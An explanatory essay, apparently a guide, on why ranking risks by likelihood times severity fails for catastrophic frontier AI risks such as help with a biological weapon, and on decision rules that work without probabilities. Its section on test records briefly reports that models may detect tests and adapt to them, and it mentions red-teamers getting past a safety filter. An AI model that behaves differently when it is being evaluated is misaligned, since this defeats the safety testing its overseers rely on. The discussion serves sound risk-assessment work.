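# High-hazard risks in AI development: early precaution and technology assessment in place of risk ranking

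## What is a high-hazard risk, and how does routine risk management work?

A high-hazard risk is one whose possible harm is so large, far-reaching or hard to undo that a low or unknown likelihood does not justify delaying action. For example, an AI model might help someone make a biological weapon. Such risks arise mainly with frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the current limit of capability. These risks fit poorly into most organisations' routine risk management, in which a team lists what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how bad each item is, and works on the highest-scoring ones first.

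That routine is decades old, and industries such as aviation and nuclear power have refined it, but its use on frontier AI is recent. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that most AI-specific standards for risk management predate general-purpose models and deal with narrow systems, which do one kind of task.

### The basic terms

A hazard is a source of possible harm, however likely or unlikely that harm is. A volcano is a hazard whether it erupts every decade or once in ten thousand years. The hazard potential of a source is how large, far-reaching and irreversible the harm from it could be.

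*AI-Related Risk* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) uses the volcano to explain two more terms. Exposure refers to the people and things that could be harmed, such as the residents and buildings on the slopes. Vulnerability is how badly they would be harmed, which depends on things like shelters and evacuation plans. Hazard, exposure and vulnerability can each be reduced in different ways. Several countries removed a hazard when they banned asbestos. Closing a cracked bridge reduces exposure without removing the hazard, and a spam filter makes its user less vulnerable. High exposure can also turn a small hazard into a large risk, which matters for a model with millions of users.

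Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, meaning how bad the harm would be if it occurred. The EU's AI Act defines risk this way, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, and ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for writers of safety standards, has much the same definition. The general standard ISO 31000 defines risk more broadly, as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, so a company using it may list a late product launch alongside a death.

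In its simplest form the combination is a multiplication:

risk = probability × severity

A 10% chance of losing £100,000 and a 1% chance of losing £1 million are equal risks when measured by expected loss, which is £10,000 for both. By the same reasoning, Zanotti and colleagues note, a huge eruption can count as a low risk if volcanologists judge it very unlikely and are fairly confident in that judgement. Such confidence is usually missing for high-hazard AI risks. Zanotti and colleagues keep the probabilistic definition of risk but consider it insufficient for assessing and reducing AI risk, partly because general-purpose systems are hard to analyse before people use them.

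### The routine, step by step

An invented example shows the routine at work. A team at an AI company is planning a general-purpose model with strong biology skills, which it hopes to sell to drug researchers as well as to ordinary businesses. Its risk register, the working list of risks with their scores and owners, has three entries:

- wrong customer answers: a shop's chatbot, running on the model, misstates the refund policy;
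- biased screening: an employer sorts job applications with the model, and the model marks down one group of applicants;
- help with a biological weapon: someone uses the model's biology skills in an attempt to kill many people.

The team first settles what system it is assessing, who is responsible and how much risk is acceptable. The cycle then starts with identifying risks. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), written for public bodies that buy or build AI tools, is a good example of ordinary practice. It advises teams to collect as many scenarios as possible, "however unlikely they may seem", using questions in nine categories from finance to security. Following that advice is enough to get the weapon onto the risk register. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) also recommends open-ended red-teaming, in which testers probe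 a model for dangers without a fixed list.

Next comes analysis. Under the UK toolkit a team scores each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and from 1 to 5 for impact and multiplies the two. Laying the scales across each other gives the five-by-five risk matrix:

| Likelihood | 1 Negligible | 2 Minor | 3 Moderate | 4 Major | 5 Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Almost certain (over 80%) | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
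| 4 Likely (50–80%) | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| 3 Possible (20–50%) | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| 2 Unlikely (5–20%) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 1 Rare (under 5%) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Suppose the team rates wrong customer answers as almost certain but minor (5 × 2 = 10), biased screening as possible and major (3 × 4 = 12), and help with a weapon as rare and catastrophic (1 × 5 = 5). Risk ranking means ordering the register by these scores, which puts help with a weapon last. The toolkit's catastrophic level starts at a financial loss of £1 million or an outage of more than a day, so help with a weapon gets the same impact score as a two-day outage.

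In the evaluation step, the team compares each score with the amount of risk it has agreed to accept. The UK toolkit has five levels of this "risk appetite", from averse to eager, and recommends that a department's board sign off on the choice. Safety engineers more often speak of a tolerable level of risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends that developers state theirs outright, as a probability and a severity. Aviation has long done this. US regulators, for example, tolerate less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. In early 2025, Campos and colleagues found no AI developer with such an explicit figure. They argue that a developer without one still has a tolerance, but that it is implicit in the choice of safeguards, where outsiders can hardly check it.

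The team then treats any risk above the line. It can avoid the risk by dropping the activity, limit it with safeguards, transfer it to someone better placed to carry it, or accept it. For the chatbot, it might have a person check the answers about refunds and accept the few errors that remain. For the screening tool, it might run tests on matched applications and write the employer's duties into the contract. Transfer and acceptance are reasonable when money is at stake, but they don't protect the people at risk. Insurance against the weapon entry would change who pays without preventing any deaths. Ziosi and colleagues therefore count only measures that make harm less likely or less severe.

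The team repeats treatment until the remaining risk is tolerable. In *AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023), developers at each stage record evidence that they have reduced a hazard's impact to a tolerable level. Where they cannot, the process flags the shortcoming as unavoidable. Finally, the team monitors the system by logging incidents, watching for drift in the model's performance, and rescoring the register after each update, and then repeats the whole process.

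### What the routine takes for granted

The cycle suits the chatbot very well. The team knows that the system consists of a model, a refund policy and a stream of customers, and it can run a trial, read a thousand conversations and count the errors. If the chatbot gives a wrong answer after launch, the shop pays the refund and the team fixes the fault. Biased screening is harder to manage because a rejected applicant may never find out about the bias, but the employer can still rerun the applications and reopen the cases.

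Routine risk management relies on counts of past failures more than it seems to. One failure per billion flight hours equals one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. Nobody can test a new aircraft for that long, so engineers calculate the figure from the failure rates of parts, which they know from earlier aircraft with similar parts. The UK toolkit acknowledges that AI projects lack historical data, and it offers substitutes: tests of the model, expert judgement, and observation of early trial versions.

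These substitutes do not work for the weapon entry. The model does not exist yet, and its makers will discover its abilities partly by testing it and partly by watching what customers do with it. There is no series of past cases from which to estimate a rate, and nobody can run the trial that would supply one. Monitoring might reveal that the model had helped an attacker, but only after people had died, so correction would come too late.

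### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

In the classic account, *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" only for situations in which people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics, as with house fires. He called everything else "uncertainty". A business that faces only risk does not need to predict how any single venture will turn out, because over many ventures the losses become a fixed cost. This is impossible under uncertainty, because the situation is "in a high degree unique" and so belongs to no group of similar instances. Most high-hazard risks are uncertainties in Knight's sense.

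Knight conceded that someone facing a single decision will express an opinion as a probability anyway, and that for that decision it makes no practical difference whether anyone measured the number. People who favor numerical estimates can fairly cite this. But Knight also thought that sensible people hardly ever treat a case as standing alone, since they expect other cases to balance it. He allowed an exception for decisions that put a person's whole fortune or life at stake. A catastrophe is that exception on a larger scale, because no run of later good luck makes up for it.

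Uncertainty in this sense still assumes that people know what harm might occur. *Late lessons from early warnings*, the European Environment Agency's set of histories of environmental and health hazards, adds a category, ignorance, for cases where they do not. Under risk, both the harm and its probability are known, as with asbestos dust since about 1965. Under uncertainty, the harm is known but its probability is not, as with antibiotics in animal feed, which might breed resistant bacteria in people. Under ignorance, the harm itself is unknown, as chlorofluorocarbons' damage to the ozone layer was before 1974. Asbestos also appears under ignorance, because its link to the cancer mesothelioma was unknown before 1959. The categories describe what people know at a given date, so a hazard can move from one to another as knowledge changes.

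Stirling concludes in *Inclusive deliberation and scientific expertise* that under uncertainty and ignorance the techniques of risk assessment are "by definition, not applicable". He is right by definition, but in practice analysts often have some evidence about likelihood and disagree over how far it applies. This condition is usually called deep uncertainty, where experts cannot agree on, or cannot give, probabilities for the outcomes that matter.

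The invented register illustrates risk, deep uncertainty and ignorance. Wrong answers to customers are a risk in Knight's sense once a trial has measured how often they occur. Help with a weapon is deeply uncertain because people can describe the outcome but can't defend a probability for it. Ignorance covers whatever is missing from the register, and frontier AI has already produced an example. Campos and colleagues observe that assessments of biological risk looked at what a model had learned in training. Models then became able to take in very long documents, so they could help with knowledge that wasn't in their training data. A register based on the earlier assessments would have omitted this hazard.

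### Averting danger and taking precaution

German has separate terms for averting a known danger (*Gefahrenabwehr*) and for precaution (*Vorsorge*), which means acting against a plausible severe harm before anyone has established its likelihood or mechanism. *Kritikalität von KI-Systemen in ihren jeweiligen Anwendungskontexten*, a 2021 white paper by Heesen, Müller-Quade, Wrobel and other members of the Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German expert platform on AI, argues that judging how critical an AI system is belongs under precaution.

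Heesen and colleagues start from hazard analysis, the usual first step in assessing a safety-critical machine. In a qualitative analysis, engineers trace the chains of cause and effect inside a system that could lead to a dangerous situation. In a quantitative analysis, they also calculate the probability of that situation from how often each cause occurs. Most hazard analysis therefore assumes a known architecture and reliable probabilities, ideally from experience with similar systems or from validated models. Heesen and colleagues write that people tend to suspect and fear the harms of new technology more than they know about them, and that the complexity of AI systems makes this worse.

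The diagnosis closely fits the weapon entry, although the white paper expressly excluded criminal misuse and military applications. It dealt mainly with systems that make or prepare decisions about people, and it focused on damage to social norms and constitutional principles. The precautions it names are also mild. A team that took only those two, sharper awareness of the problem and more research, would go on building the same model. Heesen and colleagues address the difficulty more directly when they discuss irreversible consequences. They argue that for these, an assessment before use is not enough, and developers must also decide in advance which mechanisms will operate during and after use.

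### From concept to release

How far in advance depends on the course of development, which for a frontier model has roughly six stages. In the concept stage, a team decides what the model is for and what it should be good at. The team then collects and filters data, trains the model, and tests it. Next, the company's own staff often use the model for a while, and finally the company releases it. Other schemes divide development differently. Schnitzer and colleagues, for example, combine evaluation and deployment into one stage, followed by a monitoring stage. For high-hazard risks, it helps to treat testing, internal use and release as separate stages, because a model can do harm inside the company before it is released.

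Schnitzer and colleagues advise developers to deal with hazards as early in this sequence as they can, because each stage builds on the one before. The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* contains the same advice. Removing a set of documents from the training data takes an afternoon if it is done before training. Once the model has learned from them, the team must either retrain it or try to suppress what it knows. After customers have built products on the model, any change affects those products too. If the company has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it cannot recall the copies.

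There is also a commercial argument for managing risks early. Campos and colleagues want developers to model the risks, set their risk tolerance and choose their safeguards before the final training run. Only measurement and open-ended red-teaming would then remain after training, when every week of delay to a finished model costs money.

However, a team knows least at the start. The hypothetical team is still at the concept stage, so it can easily decide whether the model needs strong biology skills at all, and whether those skills belong in the version that answers questions about refunds. But it has no model to test, so it will have to make any decision about the third entry in its register without a measurement.

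## Why does ranking by likelihood and severity fail for these risks?

In its risk register, the invented team ranked help with a biological weapon last, with a score of 5, against 10 for wrong answers about refunds and 12 for biased screening. The risk matrix is partly to blame, and the team could fix that part by multiplying real quantities instead of scores from 1 to 5. But one of those quantities is a probability, and nobody has a good estimate of the probability that the system will help with a weapon.

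### Scores that hide the size of a harm

On the UK toolkit's scales, "rare" covers every likelihood under 5%, and "catastrophic" covers every loss of £1 million or more. Suppose that wrong refund answers are certain to occur and cost the shop £20,000 a year, and that the weapon has a one in 100,000 chance of killing ten million people in the same year. The weapon's expected toll is 100 deaths, yet it scores half as much as the refunds. The scores are ranks, so moving from "minor" to "catastrophic" only raises the severity score from 2 to 5, even when the harm goes from a few thousand pounds to ten million deaths.

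The severity scale also stops too early, so ten deaths and ten million deaths get the same rating. This is normal for matrices built for ordinary accidents. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, publishes a five-by-five matrix for airports in which the top severity band starts at "at least one fatality" and the lowest likelihood band is once every ten years. These limits are workable for an airport because its worst accident is roughly the loss of an aircraft. A developer that uses the same scales cannot record that one risk in its register is a million times worse than another.

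The best-known critique of the method is mathematical. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards (for example, less than 10%). It can give the higher rating to the smaller risk. Two users can also give the same risk opposite ratings, because no objective rule determines the severity category of an uncertain consequence. Cox therefore concluded that the categories should not be used to divide a safety budget. For hazards whose severity rises as their frequency falls, he wrote, a matrix can be "worse than useless", meaning that it leads to worse decisions than picking at random.

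In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (2015), Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu explain the example behind that finding. The matrix has only two categories on each side, low and high. Hazards that are high on both sides count as high risk, hazards that are low on both count as low risk, and the mixed ones count as medium. Frequency falls in a straight line as severity rises:

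frequency = z − severity

If both scales run from 0 to 1 and are divided at 0.5, and z, the sum of severity and frequency, is 0.75, then a hazard with a severity of 0.1 has a frequency of 0.65. The matrix rates it medium, but its risk is 0.1 × 0.65 = 0.065. A hazard with a severity and frequency of 0.375 is rated low, but its risk is about 0.14. With these numbers, every low hazard carries at least as much risk as every medium one, so a manager who deals with the medium hazards first is putting the smaller risks first.

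Vatanpour and colleagues expect this pattern in many, if not most, uses of risk matrices, because past risk management has already made the most serious hazards rare. To test its effect, they placed twelve infections that people can catch from donated blood in a matrix, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), and the "low" category contained risks that differed a thousandfold. The matrix did not put any of the real infections in the wrong order across categories. They found a reversal only after generating extra data points from a curve fitted to the real ones. They advise organisations to use the matrix to start a discussion rather than to make the decision.

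A review in JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, found that most of the papers it examined had coloured their risk matrices inconsistently, so that some red cells ("unacceptable") stood for less risk than some yellow ones. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing the scores entirely with measured ranges and probability distributions. This is good advice for the chatbot, because the team can count wrong answers, estimate what they cost, and compare that cost with others.

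### When the rank depends on the guess

The same advice is hard to apply to the weapon because its probability is deeply uncertain. Suppose ten million lives are at stake and the experts can agree only that the probability lies between one in a million and one in a hundred. Expected deaths then range from 10 to 100,000. If another risk in the register has an expected toll of 500 deaths, the weapon ranks above it only if the weapon's probability exceeds one in 20,000. No evidence available at the concept stage could distinguish one in 20,000 from one in 200,000, so the person who guesses the probability also determines the ranking.

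Averaging the experts' estimates does not solve this. If five experts answer one in a million, one in 100,000, one in 10,000, one in 1,000 and one in 100, the ordinary average is about one in 450, which gives about 22,000 expected deaths. The most worried expert accounts for 90% of that total. The geometric average, which many forecasters prefer for numbers spread over several orders of magnitude, is one in 10,000, which gives 1,000 expected deaths. A team could defend either method, but the results differ by a factor of 22.

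Multiplying likelihood by severity also lets anyone push a risk to the top of the list by describing a large enough catastrophe, however improbable. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on risk assessment in public life, replies that the objection is irrelevant to AI because the probabilities of disaster that people claim are very far from tiny. That is a fair reply to someone who accepts those probabilities, but someone who doubts them will still question where the numbers came from.

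### Errors in the analysis itself

An analyst may still arrive at a low figure by careful argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is only the probability of harm if the argument is sound. To get the probability that matters, one has to add the chance that the argument has a flaw:

P(harm) = P(harm | sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | flawed) × P(flawed)

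The vertical bar means "given that the analysis is". For example, a safety report might put the probability of a catastrophe at one in a million, while a reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is seriously flawed and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is. The first term of the sum is just under one in a million. The second is 0.01 × 0.001, or ten in a million. The total is about eleven in a million, eleven times the stated figure, and most of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. If the analyst refines the argument and lowers the stated figure to one in a billion, the total only falls to about ten in a million.

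One in a thousand is a generous assumption for the rate of flawed arguments in a new field with few settled methods. Ord and colleagues distinguish failures in an argument's background theory, in the model built from that theory, and in the calculations, and they look for error rates. Journals retract about six in 100,000 biomedical papers, but one statistical estimate put the rate at between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in roughly 1–2% of drug administrations, although the sums are simple and they know that a mistake could kill. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

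Campos and colleagues found that assessments of biological risk overlooked the help an AI system can give when users supply long documents. Because this flaw is in the risk model, an assessment could get every calculation right and still reach the wrong conclusion.

If a risk estimate of one in a billion is flawed, the true risk could be much higher than stated but only slightly lower. For ordinary probabilities, Ord and colleagues accept that a flaw could just as easily mean the true risk is lower. But correcting for possible flaws changes moderate estimates very little, perhaps from 10% to 10.001%. The correction therefore mainly affects very low estimates, which are the ones a team would use to justify putting a catastrophe at the bottom of its list.

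*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a talk about whether the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, could create a black hole that destroys the Earth. In the talk, the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. If there were a one in a million chance that the physics behind this figure was wrong, and a one in a million chance of disaster in that case, the total risk would still be about one in a trillion, or 10²⁸ times his figure. That risk may be acceptable, but the reason for accepting it would have to be confidence in the physics rather than the 10⁻⁴⁰ figure.

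A second, independent analysis helps much more than a more precise first estimate. If each analysis has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. In the example above, the contribution from error falls from ten in a million to ten in a billion. But two assessments of the same AI model are seldom that independent, because they tend to use the same tests and make the same assumptions about what an attacker would try.

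### What a clean test record proves

Tests seem to offer a way out, since they replace argument with observation. But there is a limit to what a test without failures can show. If a model fails with probability *p* in each trial, the chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would still turn up 5% of the time:

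(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, the failure rate could still be 1% after 300 trials without a failure. After 10,000 unsuccessful attempts to get dangerous instructions out of a model, it could be three in 10,000. If the public then makes a million comparable attempts in a year, as many as 300 successes would be consistent with the test results. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes three million trials without a failure, and matching aviation's one in a billion would take three billion.

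The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, but a hundred rewordings of one trick are closer to one trial than to a hundred. If 10,000 attempts consist of 100 tricks with 100 rewordings each, the correct bound may be nearer 3% than the 0.03% the rule gives.

The rule's other assumption, that the trials are a fair sample of real use, does more damage when it fails. Suppose 1% of real requests are of a kind that the testers never thought of. The tests place no limit on the failure rate for those requests, so it could be as high as 100%. The bound for all requests together becomes

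0.99 × 3/n + 0.01 × 1

and it stays above 1% however large *n* grows. Attackers make this worse because they look for the untested 1% on purpose, keep trying after a refusal, and share whatever works.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) support numerical risk assessment, but in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* they acknowledge that tests of dangerous abilities can only establish a lower bound on what a model can do. When testers fail to get a model to do something, they may not have found the right approach, and Wisakanto and colleagues expect that this is the normal situation. They add that red-teaming becomes less effective as models get better at detecting a test and adapting to it.

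### The case for estimating anyway

Defenders of quantification have a serious argument for continuing despite these problems. *Big Bang, Low Bar* compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on when they warned against its fatal launch. People who manage risks often have only imprecise and disputed probabilities, drawn from experts' qualitative judgements. The essay argues that they have to use these probabilities when "doing nothing" is itself one of the options. A team that refuses to estimate the risk must still decide whether to train the model, and its decision will imply a view of the odds that nobody can inspect.

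Wisakanto and colleagues want that view written down. They adapt probabilistic risk assessment, a method from the nuclear and space industries in which engineers trace the sequences of events that could lead to an accident and estimate how likely each step is. Their assessors go systematically through an AI system's abilities, its specialist knowledge, its access to tools and the parts of society it could affect. For each of these they write scenarios as chains of cause and effect and break the probability into steps, for example:

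P(harmful scenario) = P(ability exists) × P(misuse | ability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

For example, invented values of 50%, 1% and 2% multiply to one in 10,000. The assessors then assign the scenario to one of nine likelihood levels, the lowest being for odds below one in a trillion, and one of six severity levels, the highest being global catastrophe. Team members make their estimates separately, compare their reasons where they disagree widely, and keep the highest estimate that still seems justified after the comparison. The final report shows the worst scenario in each group instead of an average, so that mild scenarios don't offset a severe one.

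The method still uses a risk matrix, a table that converts each pair of levels into a risk level from 0 to 9. But its scales are much better suited to catastrophes than the UK toolkit's, on which one in a thousand and one in a billion count as the same likelihood. Specialists from high-hazard fields reviewed the method during its development, and its practical record is short. When the paper appeared, the spreadsheet that implements it was an early version in its first user tests.

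Wisakanto and colleagues also acknowledge their method's limits. They note that people struggle to tell low probabilities apart, that estimates for unprecedented events may not be reproducible, and that such estimates can hardly be validated. For global catastrophes, they value the structured search for ways harm could occur more than the resulting figure. They also write that a lack of precise data should increase the emphasis on precaution. So on whether a low estimate justifies waiting, they are closer to the critics of ranking than their method suggests.

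Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, survey risk modelling, which they define as building scenarios and estimating their likelihood and harm together. They think each half is of little use alone, because estimates without scenarios miss risks and scenarios without estimates do not help anyone weigh options. The methods they cover include fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to its possible causes; event trees, which work forwards from a first failure; and Bayesian networks, which represent how the probability of one event depends on others.

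That dependence can matter more than any single estimate, and Touzet and colleagues complain that published work on AI tends to neglect it. Suppose an attack faces three obstacles, each of which stops 90% of attackers. If the obstacles were independent, the success rate would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. But an attacker skilled enough to pass the first obstacle is probably skilled enough to pass the others. If 90% of those who pass the first also pass each of the next two, the success rate is 8.1%, or 81 times as high.

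Touzet and colleagues concede that risk modelling for AI is at an early stage. The public examples mostly concern a single domain, such as cyberattacks or biological threats, and usually leave out part of the chain from hazard to harm. Most published estimates measure what a model can do, which is an input to a risk estimate but by itself is little guide to deaths or damage. The same review found that the nuclear, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine industries never rely on probabilities alone. Each combines them with deterministic requirements, which guarantee that specified unacceptable events will not happen. For software, some industries go further and set the required rigour by severity alone. Developers cannot yet give such guarantees for frontier models because they do not understand the models' inner workings well enough. The practice of these industries therefore supports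 estimating probabilities alongside hard limits, but it is no precedent for relying on the estimates alone.

Both methods depend on somebody having thought of the scenario. To address that problem, *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one group write detailed stories of catastrophes that have never happened, and that a separate group, with the experience of insurance underwriters, estimate how likely each is and what it would cost. An agency would then combine the estimates with data on real events, publish the result and commission the next story. The separation matters because people who invent a frightening story may come to overrate its likelihood, whereas an outsider can take the story seriously and still give it a very low probability.

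In their mathematical model, the expected loss from a type of catastrophe is its yearly rate multiplied by its average cost. An analyst who does not speculate notices an imagined catastrophe only with probability π, and so underestimates the expected loss by (1 − π) × rate × cost on average. For instance, a catastrophe with a rate of one in a thousand per year and a cost of £10 billion has an expected loss of £10 million a year. An analyst with a 20% chance of noticing it will miss £8 million of that on average.

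The precedent comes from American terrorism insurance, where a government programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb containing 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium, exploding at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday morning. No such attack had ever taken place, and the insurers were not asked how likely it was. The exercise is good evidence that underwriters can estimate the losses from an imagined disaster, but it provides no evidence that they can estimate its probability. For AI, Carpenter and colleagues offer an illustrative story about a nerve agent on the New York subway, without estimates from underwriters.

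They also admit that without a real catastrophe there is no "reality check" on the estimates. Their model handles this by adding random errors that cancel out on average, so the results are less precise but not biased. The results depend heavily on this assumption. If all the underwriters share a mistaken belief, for example that building a weapon is harder than it is, their errors will not cancel, and repeating the exercise will make everyone more confident in a wrong estimate.

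### How reliable are forecasts about AI?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base costly policies on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. A forecaster can justify a probability with a record of similar events, as a car insurer does, or with a well-tested theory, as an astronomer does for an asteroid. Neither exists for human extinction through AI, so forecasters rely on personal judgement. A good record on other questions does not help much, because nobody can check whether skill at predicting common events carries over to very rare ones. If one forecaster says 1% and another says 0.01%, the most likely outcome is that extinction does not happen, which would provide little evidence about whose estimate was better.

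Their argument is strong against a single headline probability of extinction but weaker against Wisakanto and colleagues' step-by-step estimates, some of which rest on measurements. People who cite it against regulation tend to overlook that it also applies to low estimates. If a 10% estimate is too unreliable to justify a restriction, a 0.01% estimate is too unreliable to justify going ahead without one.

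Past forecasts whose outcomes are now known offer some evidence of how well people predict AI. *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022), by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, reports that in 2021 professional forecasters predicted a best score of about 13% by June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition problems. The actual best score was about 50%. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants in a forecasting tournament when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) gives the median answers as 2035 among superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments, and 2030 among AI experts. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

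These questions were fairly easy for this subject, because they had clear answers that anyone could check within a few years. Forecasters who get them wrong deserve less trust on an unprecedented catastrophe. One step in Wisakanto and colleagues' formula is the probability that a dangerous ability exists, and in both of these cases forecasters were too slow to expect a new ability. A team that assumes its next model will not be good enough at biology to matter would be repeating that mistake. The results do not show that catastrophe is more likely than people think, since scoring well in mathematics is very different from causing mass death, and faster progress can strengthen defences too.

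### Which uses of numbers survive

Frequent failures are still easy to rank. The team can measure how often the chatbot misstates the refund policy and rank that against its other routine problems, preferably without a risk matrix.

For high-hazard risks, numbers are still useful for single steps in a scenario. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of red-teamers who get past a safety filter in 30% of attempts. That figure doesn't establish the probability of an attack, but it is reason enough to fix the filter, and a second test can show whether the fix worked. Severity estimates also remain usable, because a team can estimate how many people a pathogen or a failed power grid would affect without knowing how likely the event is, as the terrorism questionnaire does.

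An overall probability can also be a reason to act. If assessors with different assumptions all put the probability of a catastrophe above one in a thousand, the team has reason to act whichever of them is right. But a low overall probability cannot justify putting off work on the weapon by leaving it at the bottom of the register. The low figure may only reflect a flaw in the analysis, a kind of use that nobody tested, or an ability that arrived early, and each of these would make the true figure higher. The team needs some other basis for its choice, such as a decision rule that works without probabilities.

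## How can a team decide when probabilities are no guide?

Several decision rules work without probabilities. To use one, a team lists its options, the possible states of the world, and how good or bad each option would be in each state. Different rules can lead to different decisions from the same list, so the team also needs to justify its choice of rule.

### Three options and two states

The invented team can train its general-purpose model as planned. It can exclude the documents that would most help a weapon-maker, which would make the model slightly less useful to drug researchers. Or it can decide not to train the model at all. The hazard is "real" if the model, trained as planned, would give an attacker decisive help with a biological weapon, and "absent" if it would not. The table uses invented payoffs, with all benefits and harms on one scale:

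| Option | Hazard real | Hazard absent | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train as planned | −1000 | +10 | −1000 | 1000 |
| Train with dangerous data excluded | −5 | +8 | −5 | 5 |
| Do not train | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Under maximin, the team chooses the option with the best worst case. The worst cases here are −1000, −5 and 0, so the team does not train. Maximin is easy to apply because the team only has to rank the outcomes, not judge how much worse one is than another. But ignoring the size of these differences can lead the team to give up a large gain to avoid a small loss. Here it gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 5, and it would make the same choice if the gain were 8 million.

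Under minimax regret, the team chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. Regret is the gap between an option's payoff in a given state and the best payoff in that state. If the hazard is real, the best payoff is 0, so the regrets are 1000, 5 and 0. If it is absent, the best payoff is 10, so the regrets are 0, 2 and 10. The largest regrets are therefore 1000, 5 and 10, and the team trains with the dangerous data excluded, which has the smallest of the three. Not training does worse than exclusion here because the team would give up a useful model if the hazard were absent. The rule needs payoffs on a numerical scale because subtracting one rank from another is meaningless.

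Expected value does need a probability, but often only a rough one. If *p* is the probability that the hazard is real, the expected values are:

train as planned: 10 − 1010p

exclude the data: 8 − 13p

do not train: 0

A team can settle some choices without a precise probability. Excluding the data comes out best for any *p* between about 0.2% and 61.5%. If one team member puts the probability at 1% and another at 50%, they don't need to resolve the disagreement, because exclusion is the better choice at both values.

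It can't settle all of them this way. The experts' estimates in the earlier example ranged from one in a million to one in a hundred, and those with estimates below 0.2% would train as planned. But that lower limit falls as the catastrophe gets bigger. If the −1000 were −10 million, the limit would be one in five million, and all of those experts would prefer exclusion, provided it still kept the harm down to 5.

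### If the safeguard might fail

That proviso matters because the result depends on the −5, which stands for the harm that remains after the team has removed the dangerous documents. Suppose the figure is −500, because attackers can paste the missing documents into their requests. The largest regret for exclusion then rises from 5 to 500, so minimax regret favours not training, as maximin already did. The switch comes as soon as the remaining harm exceeds 10. Expected value favours exclusion only if *p* lies between about 0.4% and 1.6%, and nobody can place a deeply uncertain probability in so narrow a range. Below that range, expected value favours training as planned, and above it, not training.

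So the team would do better to study how well exclusion works than to keep debating the odds of an attack. It can test exclusion by training two small models, one with the documents and one without, and comparing them, but it can't run an equivalent experiment on attackers.

The table also doesn't show who gains and who loses. The philosopher Simon Caney objects to gambling on climate change partly because nearly all the benefits go to the people who take the risk, while the harm falls on others. Similarly, most of the invented team's +10 goes to the company and its customers, and most of the −1000 falls on people nobody consulted.

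### Which rule is the cautious one?

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* presents an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson in which maximin and minimax regret conflict. A lake is dying, and scientists disagree about whether iron acetate would save it. The treatment might work, the lake might recover without it, or the lake might die either way. Hansson values the death of the lake at −12 and the treatment's harm to animals that drink the water at −5. The worst outcome is −17 with treatment (a dead lake and harmed animals) and −12 without it, so doing nothing is the maximin choice. The largest regret is 5 with treatment and 7 without it, so treatment is the minimax regret choice.

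Hansson defends maximin as the precautionary choice because he takes precaution to mean avoiding the worst outcome. Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret, which gives some weight to lost benefits. Maximin can lead a team to wrongly reject an AI safeguard. Suppose the invented team has ruled out dropping the model, and exclusion loses 2 points and might fail completely. The worst case with exclusion is then −1002, against −1000 for training as planned, so a team using maximin would skip the safeguard to avoid losing 2 points. A team using minimax regret would keep it.

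Minimax regret is also flawed, because adding an option that the team would reject can change its choice among the others. Suppose the original table had a fourth option, in which the company drops the model and spends heavily on defences against biological attack, with a payoff of +20 if the hazard is real and −30 if it is absent. This raises the best payoff in the "real" column to 20 and the largest regret for exclusion to 25. The largest regret is 20 for not training and 40 for the new option, so the team would switch from exclusion to not training, even though it rejects the option that was added. A team that uses this rule should therefore check whether adding or removing options changes its choice.

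### Options that hold up in many futures

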